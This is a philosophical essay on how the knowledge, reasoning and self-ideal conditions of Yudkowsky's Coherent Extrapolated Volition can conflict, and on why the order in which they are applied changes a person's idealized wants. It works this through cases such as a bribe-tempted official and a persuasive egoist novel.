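# Conflicts between knowledge, reasoning and self-ideals in extrapolated volition

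## Extrapolated volition and its three conditions on the individual

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if certain conditions, such as knowing more, held. The idea is best known from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), in which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, should act on the wishes that people would share under improved conditions rather than on whatever they happen to ask for. Three of CEV's conditions apply to each person individually and may conflict with one another: the person knows more, thinks faster, and is more the person he or she wishes to be.

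Suppose Anna wants to give her savings to her brother, who says he is ill and cannot pay for treatment. He is not ill, and if Anna knew that, she would want to keep the money. If she never found out but had a year to think, she would conclude that a stranger's illness matters as much as her brother's, and would want to send the savings to a hospital that could treat forty people with them. Anna has also always wished she were someone who stands by her family without asking for proof. If she were that person, but her knowledge and reasoning stayed as they are, she would give her brother the money without her current doubts. There are therefore three answers to what Anna would want, each with some claim to be hers, and she cannot follow all three with the same savings.

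### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky's first example doesn't have this problem. Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but there is also a sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition". A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

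Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will regret not choosing B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted the diamond, and chose A only because he thought it held the diamond. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These are different tests, which is easy to miss because all four favour B here. Disappointment and regret concern how Fred will feel afterwards, his wish for the diamond is something he already has, and the choice he would have made with better information is hypothetical. In harder cases the tests can give different results, since a person may end up content with something that no informed version of them would have chosen.

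The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people hardly notice they are extrapolating and just say "Fred wants box B". Yudkowsky then considers a case that requires much more extrapolation. He makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what this Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. Still, some of his present wishes apply directly. He would not want a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even if he had never seen a paperclip.

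To estimate what Fred would want, the AI would use a procedure that Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, which starts from a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows. When a reader asked how this would work, Yudkowsky described imaginary upgrades: inserting new knowledge into the person, having them sit down and think for a year, and watching what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The AI would try to predict the results of these upgrades without performing them on the actual person.

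### The three conditions

The core of the 2004 formula is the wish people would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky calls the wording poetic but explains each phrase. Each is an idealization condition, a way to imagine the person improved before working out what they want.

"Knew more" is the informational condition. In the diamond example, if Fred knew that the diamond was in box B rather than box A, he would predictably say "I want box B". Yudkowsky also describes a stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky concludes only that this Fred's volition is muddled.

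"Thought faster" is the deliberative condition. Suppose someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, without learning any new facts about the world, they would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches "faster" to include thinking smarter, but only through "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", such as more computing power or more neurons. As he defines it, the condition gives Fred more of the thinking he already does rather than a better way of thinking, so if Fred has a habit of making excuses for himself, he would use the extra computing power for that too.

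The last phrase is the self-endorsement condition. Yudkowsky observes that all people have parts of themselves that they would change if they could. A man may want revenge and also want not to want it. His wish not to want revenge is a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires. Many such desires together make up his self-ideal, his idea of the kind of person he wants to be.

In the story, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. His real motive is hatred, and the talk of protecting others is rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky stipulates that this hope would deepen over the years and survive Fred's discovery that celestial beings are a myth. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would repudiate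 the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

The verdict is hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on the stipulations. Fred stops believing the myth when he learns more, but he keeps the ideal, and years of growth strengthen it. The conditions all support the same verdict because Yudkowsky set up the case that way. If Fred had renounced hatred only because he expected to turn into a celestial being, learning the truth might have ended the ideal too, and nothing in him would then have opposed the hatred. Yudkowsky notes that people may want things they would not want to want if they knew more and thought faster. This puts one condition inside another, which raises the question of the order of evaluation, the sequence in which to apply the conditions.

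The formula's fourth phrase, "had grown up farther together", adds the influence people have on one another, which is outside the present subject. Current usage often leaves it out too. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion takes place, people often use "CEV" to mean what an idealized version of one person would want, without reference to an AI.

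### Distance, spread and muddle

The further a dynamic's result is from what Fred actually decided, the less obvious it is that the result is still his. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. It is measured from the person's actual decision. At short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation, as Fred would with box B. At medium distance, the answer would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after extended education and argument; Yudkowsky puts the sparing of Steve here. At long distance, the present self finds the answer incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Distance depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely altered their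 own minds, they would treat Fred's regret over Steve much as they treat his regret over the wrong box, and call the distance short.

Spread is unpredictability. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum randomness, unknown causes, or a calculation too large to carry out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they did not.

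Extrapolating someone's wish to be better can add a lot of distance, and it can either increase or reduce spread. If a person has not decided what kind of person to be, Yudkowsky estimates that hundreds or millions of their other decisions may be uncertain. Someone else may be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, when a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia.

The measures are there to make the AI cautious. Where spread and muddle run too high, a young AI should not guess; it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. Distance should weaken "do this" much more than it weakens "don't". If unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes there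 are. (Later in the same paper Yudkowsky demoted such rules about influence to optional extras.)

### The later version

Yudkowsky later restated the idea for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and mathematics. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives three directions of extrapolation for an individual: increased knowledge, increased consideration of arguments, and increased reflectivity. The example for knowledge is a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring lemonade because the friend would want it if they knew. The example for arguments is someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The example for reflectivity is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes out of what feels like goodness of heart, until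 a printout of their own emotions shows bitterness toward people who wear them.

The knowledge condition is almost unchanged since 2004. The deliberative condition now concerns arguments more than speed, and it excludes some ways of changing a person's mind. The companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, counts the extra arguments only if they are not "hacking my brain", since a pattern of rotating spirals might conceivably change a mind just as a proof does. The page uses standards that the person would endorse to tell a valid argument from one that is merely persuasive. The deliberative condition therefore depends partly on the person's own approval.

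The larger change is in the last direction. Reflectivity means greater knowledge of oneself and, to some degree, greater self-control, and the definition no longer mentions the self one wishes to be. Self-knowledge is a kind of knowledge and seems less mysterious than an ideal, but a self-ideal is still needed, and the person has to supply it. The printout changes the campaigner's mind only because the campaigner already disapproves of making laws out of bitterness. A campaigner who looked at the same printout and thought "quite right, I can't stand them" would go on campaigning.

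Self-control raises the same difficulty more sharply, because its effect depends on which part of the person is in control. Fred's conviction that hatred never justifies killing could restrain his hatred, but a more disciplined Fred could just as well suppress his scruples, as many people who have done terrible things thought they were doing. In a parenthesis on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky notes that talk of self-control raises the further problem of which parts of a person ought to control the rest, and he leaves it open.

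### A theory of the good and a goal for a machine

Philosophers had already defined a person's good by the wants of an idealized self. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) illustrates the motive with someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Heathwood traces this approach to Henry Sidgwick, who formulated such a view but did not ultimately accept it, and to John Rawls, for whom a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's work, calls these theories by their usual name, full-information accounts. Some later versions, including Peter Railton's, consider what the idealized self would want for the actual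 one, because a fully informed self may want caviar even if it is no good to a person who has never learned to like it. Sidgwick's and Rawls's formulas idealize information and reflection but have no separate condition about the person one wishes to be.

The aim is also different. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, stresses that on theories of this kind a thing is good for a person because she would want it, so the right sort of desire grounds her good and does not merely track it. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents Yudkowsky's proposal as something more practical, a system for discovering what goals people would on reflection want intelligent machines to have, as an alternative to programming in a moral theory. The forum contributors lukeprog and crazy88, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), conclude that a definition of value has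 to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI's method for finding out what people value needs only to be reasonably accurate.

This makes conflict between the conditions somewhat less serious for the machine than for the theory. On the LessWrong page, Yudkowsky explains that he never meant "coherent" as a promise that extrapolated people would be coherent, and that the AI should act on the parts that are and elsewhere keep satisfactory options open. But keeping options open is sometimes one of the disputed answers. A machine that leaves Anna's savings where they are has done what the informed Anna wants and the other two do not. Yudkowsky also makes a claim about ethics, because the companion page on Arbital identifies what is right for a given person at a given moment with the result of the extrapolation. If the extrapolation has no single result, "right" has no meaning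 in those cases under that theory.

Recent writers on AI are wary of the proposal for related reasons. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI to human aspirations, argues that "knew more, thought faster" brings accuracy and competence, which outside evidence can check, but not honesty. If idealized people endorsed some kindly deception, a machine following their volition would deceive. The argument applies to the individual as well.

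### Conflict and uncertainty

A conflict between conditions is different from ordinary uncertainty about what someone would want, though the two are easy to confuse. After a year of thought, Anna might choose the hospital, or she might decide that family comes first after all. This is uncertainty about the result of one condition, which Yudkowsky calls spread, and a better model of Anna's mind might reduce it. A person who has not decided whom they wish to be is also a case of uncertainty. The AI then has a reason to wait, because the person may yet decide.

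Anna's original problem is different. Suppose the AI can predict with certainty that she would keep the money if she knew about her brother, send it to the hospital if she thought for a year, and pay him if she were the person she wishes to be. There is no spread in any of these answers, and no further fact about her mind would determine which one to use. They need not differ much in distance either, since the present Anna could understand each one if somebody explained it to her. Reporting a one-in-three chance of each would not help, because the numbers would look like a forecast of what Anna wants, when the only thing left undetermined is how to combine the conditions.

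Some disagreements of this sort disappear when a single imagined self gets all the improvements at once. If the Anna who stands by her family learned that her brother had lied, she might decide that loyalty does not extend to fraud. But she might also refuse to look at the evidence, because her ideal was to be loyal without asking for proof.

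## Why the order in which the conditions are applied can change the result

Giving an imagined Anna all the improvements at once may not avoid the need to put them in order. Someone still has to work out what this Anna would be like, and the answer may depend on whether she hears about her brother while she still has her doubts or after she has become a person who never asks for proof. Similarly, adding 3 to 10 and then doubling gives 26, but doubling 10 and then adding 3 gives 23.

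CEV settles one question of order. Before the AI works out Fred's volition, Yudkowsky has it determine which of his desires Fred would want it to consider. A man ashamed of his envy, for example, might want it left out. But this leaves open whether the AI should rely on the wishes of Fred as he is now, a Fred who knows more, one who has thought for longer, or one who is already the person he wishes to be. Yudkowsky was also still worried about a loop, since the AI would have to predict what people will value in a future that its own actions largely determine.

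### Three operations

We can think of each condition as an operation that takes a person with certain beliefs, desires and self-ideals and returns a somewhat different person. K adds knowledge, T adds reasoning, and W moves the person toward their self-ideals.

The effect of W depends on the ideals the person has when it is applied. If K or T has already changed those ideals, W will change the person differently, or not at all. The phrase "the people we wished we were" is ambiguous about whether the wishing comes before or after the learning. Applying W first can also change the effect of K, because an angry person and a calm one can learn the same fact and come away wanting different things.

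The three conditions can be applied in six different orders if all the knowledge is added at once. But knowledge consists of separate facts, and how someone reacts to a fact can depend on what they already know. The order in which they learn the facts can therefore also affect the result, and ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 different orders.

### The honest official

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard raises a difficulty for full-information accounts. He describes an honest official who refuses bribes but would be corrupted by vivid thoughts of what they could buy. If the official appreciated the facts more fully, he would take the bribes, but it seems odd to conclude that taking them is what he really wants or what is good for him.

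A few arbitrary numbers turn this into an illustration of why order matters. Suppose the official decides by comparing two weights. Honesty has a weight of 5 and his appetite for gain has a weight of 4, so he refuses bribes, though not by much. He also has an ideal: he would like to be someone whom money hardly tempts. The rules are:

- K gives him a vivid idea of what the bribes could buy, which doubles his appetite.
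- W, if he still has the ideal, cuts the appetite he feels to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.
- If the appetite he feels ever exceeds his honesty, he drops the ideal for good.

If K comes first, his appetite rises from 4 to 8. That is more than 5, so he drops the ideal, and there is then no ideal left for W to apply. He ends up taking bribes, because 8 outweighs 5.

If W comes first, the appetite he feels falls from 4 to 1, and K then doubles it to only 2. He now knows exactly what the money could buy, but he turns it down because his appetite of 2 is outweighed by the 5 against it. The two officials know the same things and have gone through the same two improvements, but one of them is corrupt.

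The order matters because K can remove the ideal that W depends on. If the official could never lose his ideal, he would end up at 2 in either order, since doubling and quartering 4 always gives 2.

### Why repeating the operations does not help

Repeating the operations until the official stops changing would not settle the matter, because both officials are already fixed points, meaning that further rounds would not change them. The crook learns nothing if he hears again what bribes could buy, and he has no ideal for W to act on. The honest official also knows about the purchases, and W has already cut his appetite to a quarter of its full strength of 8. Each might even pass the easy test of approving of how he got there.

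Yudkowsky allowed for something similar in the procedure itself. He wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", each leading to its own stable final definition, though they might also all converge. He suggested that a CEV could survey the starting points and end points to see whether one obviously stood out as best. Most people comparing the two officials would say that the honest one obviously does, but they would say so because they value honesty, which isn't one of the conditions.

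Running K and W at the same time doesn't avoid the problem. The result still depends on how fast each one goes, so an instruction to run them together must also specify their speeds. If both proceed evenly, the appetite the official feels rises to about 4.1 and then falls to 2, and he keeps his ideal. But if K adds slightly more than a quarter of the extra appetite before W starts, the appetite he feels passes 5 and he loses the ideal.

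Gibbard was criticizing full-information accounts, but a commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that some criticisms of such theories may also apply to CEV. Gibbard's does, because the two officials give opposite answers to the only question they are asked.

### Learning half the story

So far the official has learned only one fact about bribery. A second fact is the harm it does. For example, a builder who pays him to overlook a bad roof may be putting that roof over a school. When the official appreciates this harm, his honesty rises from 5 to 9. If he learns both facts together, he compares an appetite of 8 with an honesty of 9 and keeps his ideal. W can then cut his appetite to 2.

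If he learns about the purchases first, he drops the ideal at 8 against 5, and learning about the harm afterwards does not bring it back. If the harm can still move him, his honesty rises to 9 and he refuses bribes again, but W can no longer help him, and a slightly better offer would be enough for him to accept.

| What happens, in order | Appetite he feels | Honesty | Ideal | The bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
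| Nothing | 4 | 5 | Keeps it | Refuses |
| Purchases, then W | 8 | 5 | Drops it | Takes it |
| W, then purchases | 2 | 5 | Keeps it | Refuses |
| Both facts together | 8 | 9 | Keeps it | Refuses |
| Both facts together, then W | 2 | 9 | Keeps it | Refuses |
| Purchases, then harm, then W | 8 | 9 | Drops it | Refuses |

Even before W is applied, the official refuses bribes if he knows neither fact or both facts, but takes them if he knows only about the purchases. The half-informed official is therefore the worst of the three by the standards of the other two, without appeal to any outside view about honesty. By those same standards, a procedure meant to inform him fully that stops after telling him about the purchases leaves him worse than if he had learned nothing.

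This may seem to contradict Good's theorem, a result in decision theory on which it is always rational to gather reliable information before making a decision if the information is free. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. They say the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. But the official would be in trouble even if the theorem were true. The usual argument for it judges a decision by how well it serves the person's aims, and assumes that those aims stay the same while the information comes in. K changes the official's aims. If he wants to stay honest and knows how he reacts to daydreams about money, he has good reason to refuse them even when they are free.

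### The second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied a related problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Suppose the best possible outcome requires several conditions to hold together, and something prevents one of them from holding. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that meeting the remaining conditions, even if possible, is then usually no longer the best thing to do. For example, if one industry cannot be made efficient, making all the others efficient will not necessarily give people the most welfare.

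For example, suppose three quantities must add up to 3, and the value of a combination is their product. The best choice is 1, 1 and 1, with a value of 1. Now suppose the third quantity must be twice the first. You could still keep the second and third equal, as they were in the best choice, by choosing 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, which gives a value of 0.864. Choosing 2/3, 1 and 4/3 gives up that equality but has a higher value, about 0.889.

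Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theory's mathematics is not specific to economics. It requires a set of quantities, a function F that gives the value of each combination, and a function G that limits which combinations are possible. At the best combination, the rate at which you could exchange any two quantities without losing value equals the rate at which the limit lets you exchange them. For quantities i and n, this is Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, where each subscript marks the effect of a small increase in that quantity. If something makes this equality fail for one pair, the best combination still available will generally violate it for other pairs too. Wiens notes exceptions when F and G meet strict separability conditions, which roughly means that the quantities contribute independently of one another.

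Wiens extends the theorem to ideals of society. In his example, the value of a society is the product of its equality, freedom and security, e × f × s, and the limit is f + e²s² = 1. The ideal society has two thirds of full freedom. Wiens then supposes something doubles the prescribed ratio of freedom to security, and finds that the best remaining society has 0.8 of full freedom and also departs from the ideal ratio of freedom to equality. He says this society could still keep that ratio. But both of his ideal ratios reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society cannot depart from one and keep the other. This doesn't affect the general theorem, but it means the example doesn't illustrate it.

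The official's case is only analogous to the theorem. Lipsey and Lancaster assumed that quantities vary continuously and that small changes make small differences to value, but the official either has his ideal or doesn't, and he can lose it when his appetite rises from 5 to 5.01. A missing fact is also more like a cap on one quantity than a distorted ratio between two, and Wiens finds that caps don't lead to surprising results. If equality in the society in his example cannot rise above 0.6, the best response is to keep freedom where it was and make up the difference with more security.

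A looser comparison, which Wiens takes from the economist Amartya Sen, fits the official better. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either of them to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red. The red wine stands for the fully informed official, the white for the ignorant one, and the mixture for the official who knows only what bribes could buy. Schwarz gives a numerical version in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, where the ideal amount of something may be 7 but the best amount below 6 could be 2.

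Schwarz also explains when getting closer to the ideal would be safe. If the features are good in themselves, their values add up, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal. Partial improvement can't be defended this way by saying that knowledge is good in itself, because the informational condition is there for what knowledge does to a person's wants. The official's knowledge of what bribes could buy may well be worth having for its own sake, but it still makes his wants a worse guide to whether he should take one.

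### Three kinds of conflict

How to handle a conflict depends on what kind it is. When the order changes the result, as it does for the official who learns only about the purchases, more than one possible self satisfies both conditions, and these selves disagree. Choosing between the honest official and the crook requires a fixed order or some other rule.

In other cases no possible self meets both conditions. Suppose the official has a stricter ideal and wants to be someone who has never thought of what a bribe could buy. Nobody can have a vivid idea of what a bribe could buy and also be that person. If the ideal survives, K gives him the thought, W removes it, and K restores it. There is no fixed point, so the result depends on which operation comes last. Choosing an order would produce an answer, but only by overriding one of the conditions. Anna would be in the same position if her ideal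 of loyalty forbade her ever to know whether her brother was telling the truth.

Conditions can also disagree when partly met but agree when fully met. The official would give up his ideal if he learned only about the purchases, but would keep it if he learned both facts. Fully informing him before drawing any conclusion resolves this conflict without ranking knowledge and the ideal.

It is hard to tell partway through extrapolation whether a conflict is temporary. After the official has learned about the purchases, he looks the same whether or not he has yet to learn some fact about harm. The conflict will end if he learns that bribery in his office does a great deal of harm, but will remain if it does little. An actual procedure will always stop short of full information, so we can't assume that a conflict or an agreement it finds would last.

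### When the order would not matter

Often the order makes no difference. Learning which box holds the diamond doesn't affect Fred's wish to stop hating people, and if he did stop, he would still want the diamond. K and W act on separate parts of him, so either can be applied first.

Even for the official, the order matters only if his honesty starts at 4 or more but below 8. If it starts at 8 or more, the daydream about money can't make him drop his ideal, and he ends up at 2 in either order. If it starts below 4, he has already dropped the ideal before anyone tries to improve him. The width of the range where order matters depends on K. If thinking about the purchases raised his appetite only from 4 to 5, it would never exceed his starting honesty of 5, and the order would not matter for him.

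It would also help if he regained a lost ideal whenever his honesty outweighed his appetite. This would not change the result for the official who knows only about the purchases, because his appetite stays at 8 and his honesty at 5. But once he learned about the harm, his honesty would rise to 9 and the ideal would return. W could then act on it, reducing his appetite to 2. With both facts and enough rounds, he would reach this result whatever the order. How much the order matters therefore depends partly on whether people tend to regain ideals they have lost.

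### What the numbers leave out

The numbers were chosen to make the order matter, so the example shows that it can matter but not how often it does. People don't have measurable weights for honesty and appetite, and they often can't say beforehand what would make them give up an ideal. The example also leaves out T. In practice, more thinking might lead the official to work out the harm for himself, or it might help him find an excuse.

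The example also combines knowledge with vividness. The official presumably already knew that money buys things, and K mostly adds a picture of him in a better house. Full-information accounts often ask for vivid appreciation because a fact that someone merely accepts may not influence what they want. That applies to the school roof as well as the house. One could try to save the official by limiting K to plain facts, but then K should not make the harm vivid either, and it might not raise his honesty to 9.

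A real official would also have some control over the order. If he knows he is weak, he may stay away from expensive shops until his habits are more settled, which amounts to applying W before K. An official who had already been corrupted would see no reason to do this.

The most questionable rule is that he gives up the ideal once his appetite is stronger than his honesty. A man can be badly tempted, and even take the money, while still wishing he were honest. If the official were like that, K would make him take bribes for a while, but he would keep his ideal, and W would then lower his appetite from 8 to 2. He would end up honest in either order.

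## When knowledge destroys an ideal

The official lost his ideal under a rule made up for the example, but people lose ideals for more varied reasons. A fact may reveal that an ideal rests on a mistake, or that someone holds it from a motive they dislike. Facts can also weaken an ideal without giving any reason to reject it. And a few ideals require a person not to know certain things, so finding out ends them whatever the answer is. The informational condition exposes the imagined person to all of these effects. Some of the ideals that disappear were errors, but the actual person would be sorry to lose others.

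### Ideals that rest on a mistake

Suppose a doctor wants to be someone who never tells dying patients how ill they are, because she believes the truth would frighten them and shorten their lives. She then reads several good studies which find that informed patients live just as long and are no more frightened, and she stops wanting to be that kind of doctor.

The studies corrected the doctor's ideal of keeping silent, because she held it for her patients' sake and it did nothing for them. We could check this by asking her, before she reads the studies, whether finding out that silence doesn't help her patients would be a reason to stop wanting to be a doctor who keeps silent. She would say yes. The same question gives a rough test for other cases. When a fact ends someone's ideal, the change is a correction if the person said beforehand that the fact would be a reason to give the ideal up,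 and a loss if they said it wouldn't.

The test uses the person's own standards, so nobody has to draw up a list of good ideals first. But people can't answer questions about facts they have never imagined, and some will say no out of stubbornness. The test also gives the earlier self's judgment priority over the later self's.

Even when an ideal rests on a plain factual mistake, it is easy to misidentify what the person was wrong about. A man wants to be like his grandfather, who he believes hid refugees in his cellar during a war. Old letters reveal that the grandfather reported them to the police. The man no longer wants to be like his grandfather, but he may want more than ever to be someone who hides refugees. He was wrong only about who had lived up to the ideal. A procedure that recorded the ideal as "be like Grandfather" and then deleted it would also delete his admiration for courage.

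### Betty's motives

Betty, a character in a thought experiment about idealized values, feels passionately about a political cause. She doesn't know that her passion comes from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and to fit in with the people around her. If she knew, she would reject it.

This looks like a correction. Betty would probably say in advance that such a discovery would be a reason to stop, because she wants to act from conviction. She still holds that ideal after the discovery, and it is her reason for giving up the cause. She loses her passion and a flattering image of the person she already is.

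She could overreact, though. Plenty of people take up good work to impress somebody and are still doing it years after they have lost touch. If Betty would stop campaigning if Beatrice never heard about it, the wish to impress still keeps her going. But if she would carry on anyway, the discovery concerns only how her passion began, and giving it up out of embarrassment would be a loss. A Betty who knew all her motives would know whether she would carry on, so she might keep a commitment that a partly informed Betty would drop.

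Self-knowledge could also end the ideal of acting from conviction. Betty might learn that nearly everybody's motives are mixed, including those of the people she most admires, and stop wanting something that nobody achieves. This change corrects a mistake about people if she had hoped to become perfectly sincere. But if she saw sincerity as something to keep working towards, she would have said in advance that being unable to reach it was no reason to stop.

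### Wearing an ideal down

Tom volunteers on a lifeboat and wants to be the kind of man who goes out in any weather. He knows that crews sometimes drown. Suppose someone shows him a film of a drowning every morning for three months, and by the end he no longer wants to be that kind of man. The film is accurate, but Tom could have described the danger himself beforehand, and he would have said it was no reason to stop wanting to be brave, because bravery requires danger. By the advance question, he has lost his ideal without learning anything that counts against it.

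On one well-known theory, however, the film may have revealed that Tom's ideal was irrational. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed asking what a person would rationally desire instead of what is good. He imagined a process called cognitive psychotherapy, which needs no therapist, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt borrowed from methods that clinical psychologists used but kept only the confrontation with facts and logic. He excluded evaluative language, the influence of someone with prestige, rewards and punishments, and artificial states such as relaxation.

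The theory is attractive for desires that began by accident. A woman bitten by a dog at age four may still want to avoid every dog. If she repeatedly and vividly reminded herself how rarely dogs bite, the desire might fade, and few people would say she had lost anything.

But a desire can survive repetition just because it is stubborn. Brandt accepted that some desires, learned very firmly at an early age, would resist any amount of cognitive psychotherapy and therefore count as rational. Sennett gives the examples of a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the dangers and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If repetition doesn't weaken their cravings, the cravings count as rational, while Tom's wish to be brave does not. An ideal adopted at twenty is probably easier to weaken than an appetite held since childhood, so the test may eliminate self-ideals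 more readily than the desires those ideals are supposed to restrain.

### Velleman, Loeb and the best reply

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), objected that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can leave a person with different desires. Tom could learn about drowning from a film, a table of casualties or a widow's letter. A film of people lifeboats rescue would be as accurate as a film of people they don't. Choosing the most vivid representation doesn't solve this problem, because a close-up and a wide shot make different things vivid.

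Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises the related worry that information can change what someone wants without giving them a reason for the change. After ninety mornings of the film, Tom may simply feel sick when he thinks of the sea. Sennett similarly argues that Brandt's conditions of vividness, repetition and timing are neither facts nor logic. People can believe that Paris is in France without hearing it ninety times. Brandt kept these conditions but excluded relaxation, although some therapies work by combining facts with relaxation, and it is hard to say why one aid is acceptable and the other isn't. Drugs and conditioning change desires too. If a pill would also have ended Tom's ideal, the fact that the film ended it is weak evidence that the ideal depended on his not facing the facts about drowning.

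Brandt saw that his method might remove too much. Almost any learned liking, including a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, might weaken if people kept reminding themselves how they acquired it. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, answers that this is no distinction, because the effect of a treatment nobody has carried out is still only hypothetical. This objection seems too strong. What a glass would do if it fell is also hypothetical, but there is usually a fact about it. The problem for Brandt is that he hasn't specified the number of repetitions or the kind of film, and until someone does, there is no single effect the treatment would have on Tom.

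The best reply for full-information accounts is to consider many accurate presentations instead of searching for an ideal one. If the doctor would abandon her ideal whether she read the studies, heard about them from a colleague or watched interviews with patients, then what she learned explains the change. If Tom would abandon his after films of drownings but not after films of rescues or a balanced report, then the presentation explains it. This largely answers Velleman for ideals that respond in the same way to every accurate presentation. It partly answers Loeb, since a change that depends on what somebody has learned should still occur if print replaced film, while nausea from ninety mornings of film probably would not. The reply is incomplete because a fact might upset a person in every medium without giving them a reason to change.

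Another drawback of the reply is that it leaves many desires neither rational nor irrational. Brandt allowed no such group, but Sennett thinks he should have, for desires that the facts don't affect. Tom's ideal would belong there too, because the facts don't move it in any consistent direction.

Vividness sometimes teaches people something. A recruit who has only read about storms may say after the first showing that he had no idea what they were like, and he may be right to reconsider. If he reconsiders only after the ninetieth showing, it is much less believable that he did so because he learned what storms are like.

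### The egoist novel

The discussion that introduced Betty also includes a harder case. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, we have to decide whether that better-informed version of her has read the novel.

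She would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened her eyes. Arbital excludes arguments that hack a person's brain, but this doesn't settle which description is right, because the exclusion relies on standards the person would endorse, and hers change as she reads.

The altruist's conversion counts as a loss under the advance question, because she can say now that a persuasive and accurate novel about selfish people is no reason to become one. But a slave owner who learned that a truthful novel would turn him into an abolitionist could have given the same answer, and most people would call his conversion a correction. One could defend the test by asking him something more basic. Perhaps he already believes that nobody who grieves for a child as he does should be property, but has never admitted that the people he owns grieve in that way. The novel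 then makes him face a fact that he would have accepted as relevant. The altruist may have no belief that would make the facts in the egoist novel relevant in this way.

The reply to Velleman suggests another check, which is to give the woman a plain summary of the novel's claims: that the altruists wear themselves out, the people they help resent it, and the egoists sleep well. If she says that she would have to think again if life were like that, she is responding to information in the novel. If the summary leaves her unmoved but the full text would still convert her, the conversion would be due mostly to the characters and the prose. But a good novel may convey things that no summary can, such as what it is like to live without guilt. A summary of a novel that teaches compassion would probably be unconvincing too.

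The egoist novel may persuade readers only because it is about egoism. If the author's technique could have persuaded them of anything, the ideal they took from the novel might seem suspect. But people also become attached to their families and home towns by processes that would have attached them to different ones in other circumstances, and few would want extrapolation to remove those attachments.

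In the case as described, the change is better judged a loss. Nothing in the book is false, but it also contains nothing that the woman can recognize from outside as counting against altruism, and the book produced her later approval of it. This verdict is provisional because she may have a commitment that she hasn't noticed. Her later self, who has read more, also disagrees with it, so Connie Rosati's question about what authority such an informed self has over the actual person applies fully here.

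### Ideals that depend on not knowing

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. The honest official's daydreams fall under its category of temptation. Tom's film is an evocation hazard, in which the way someone conveys a fact triggers unwanted states of mind, and the novel might be a mindset hazard, which changes a person's basic outlook. Bostrom also describes goods that consist partly in what a person believes or attends to. Information can destroy these goods directly, without tempting or upsetting anyone.

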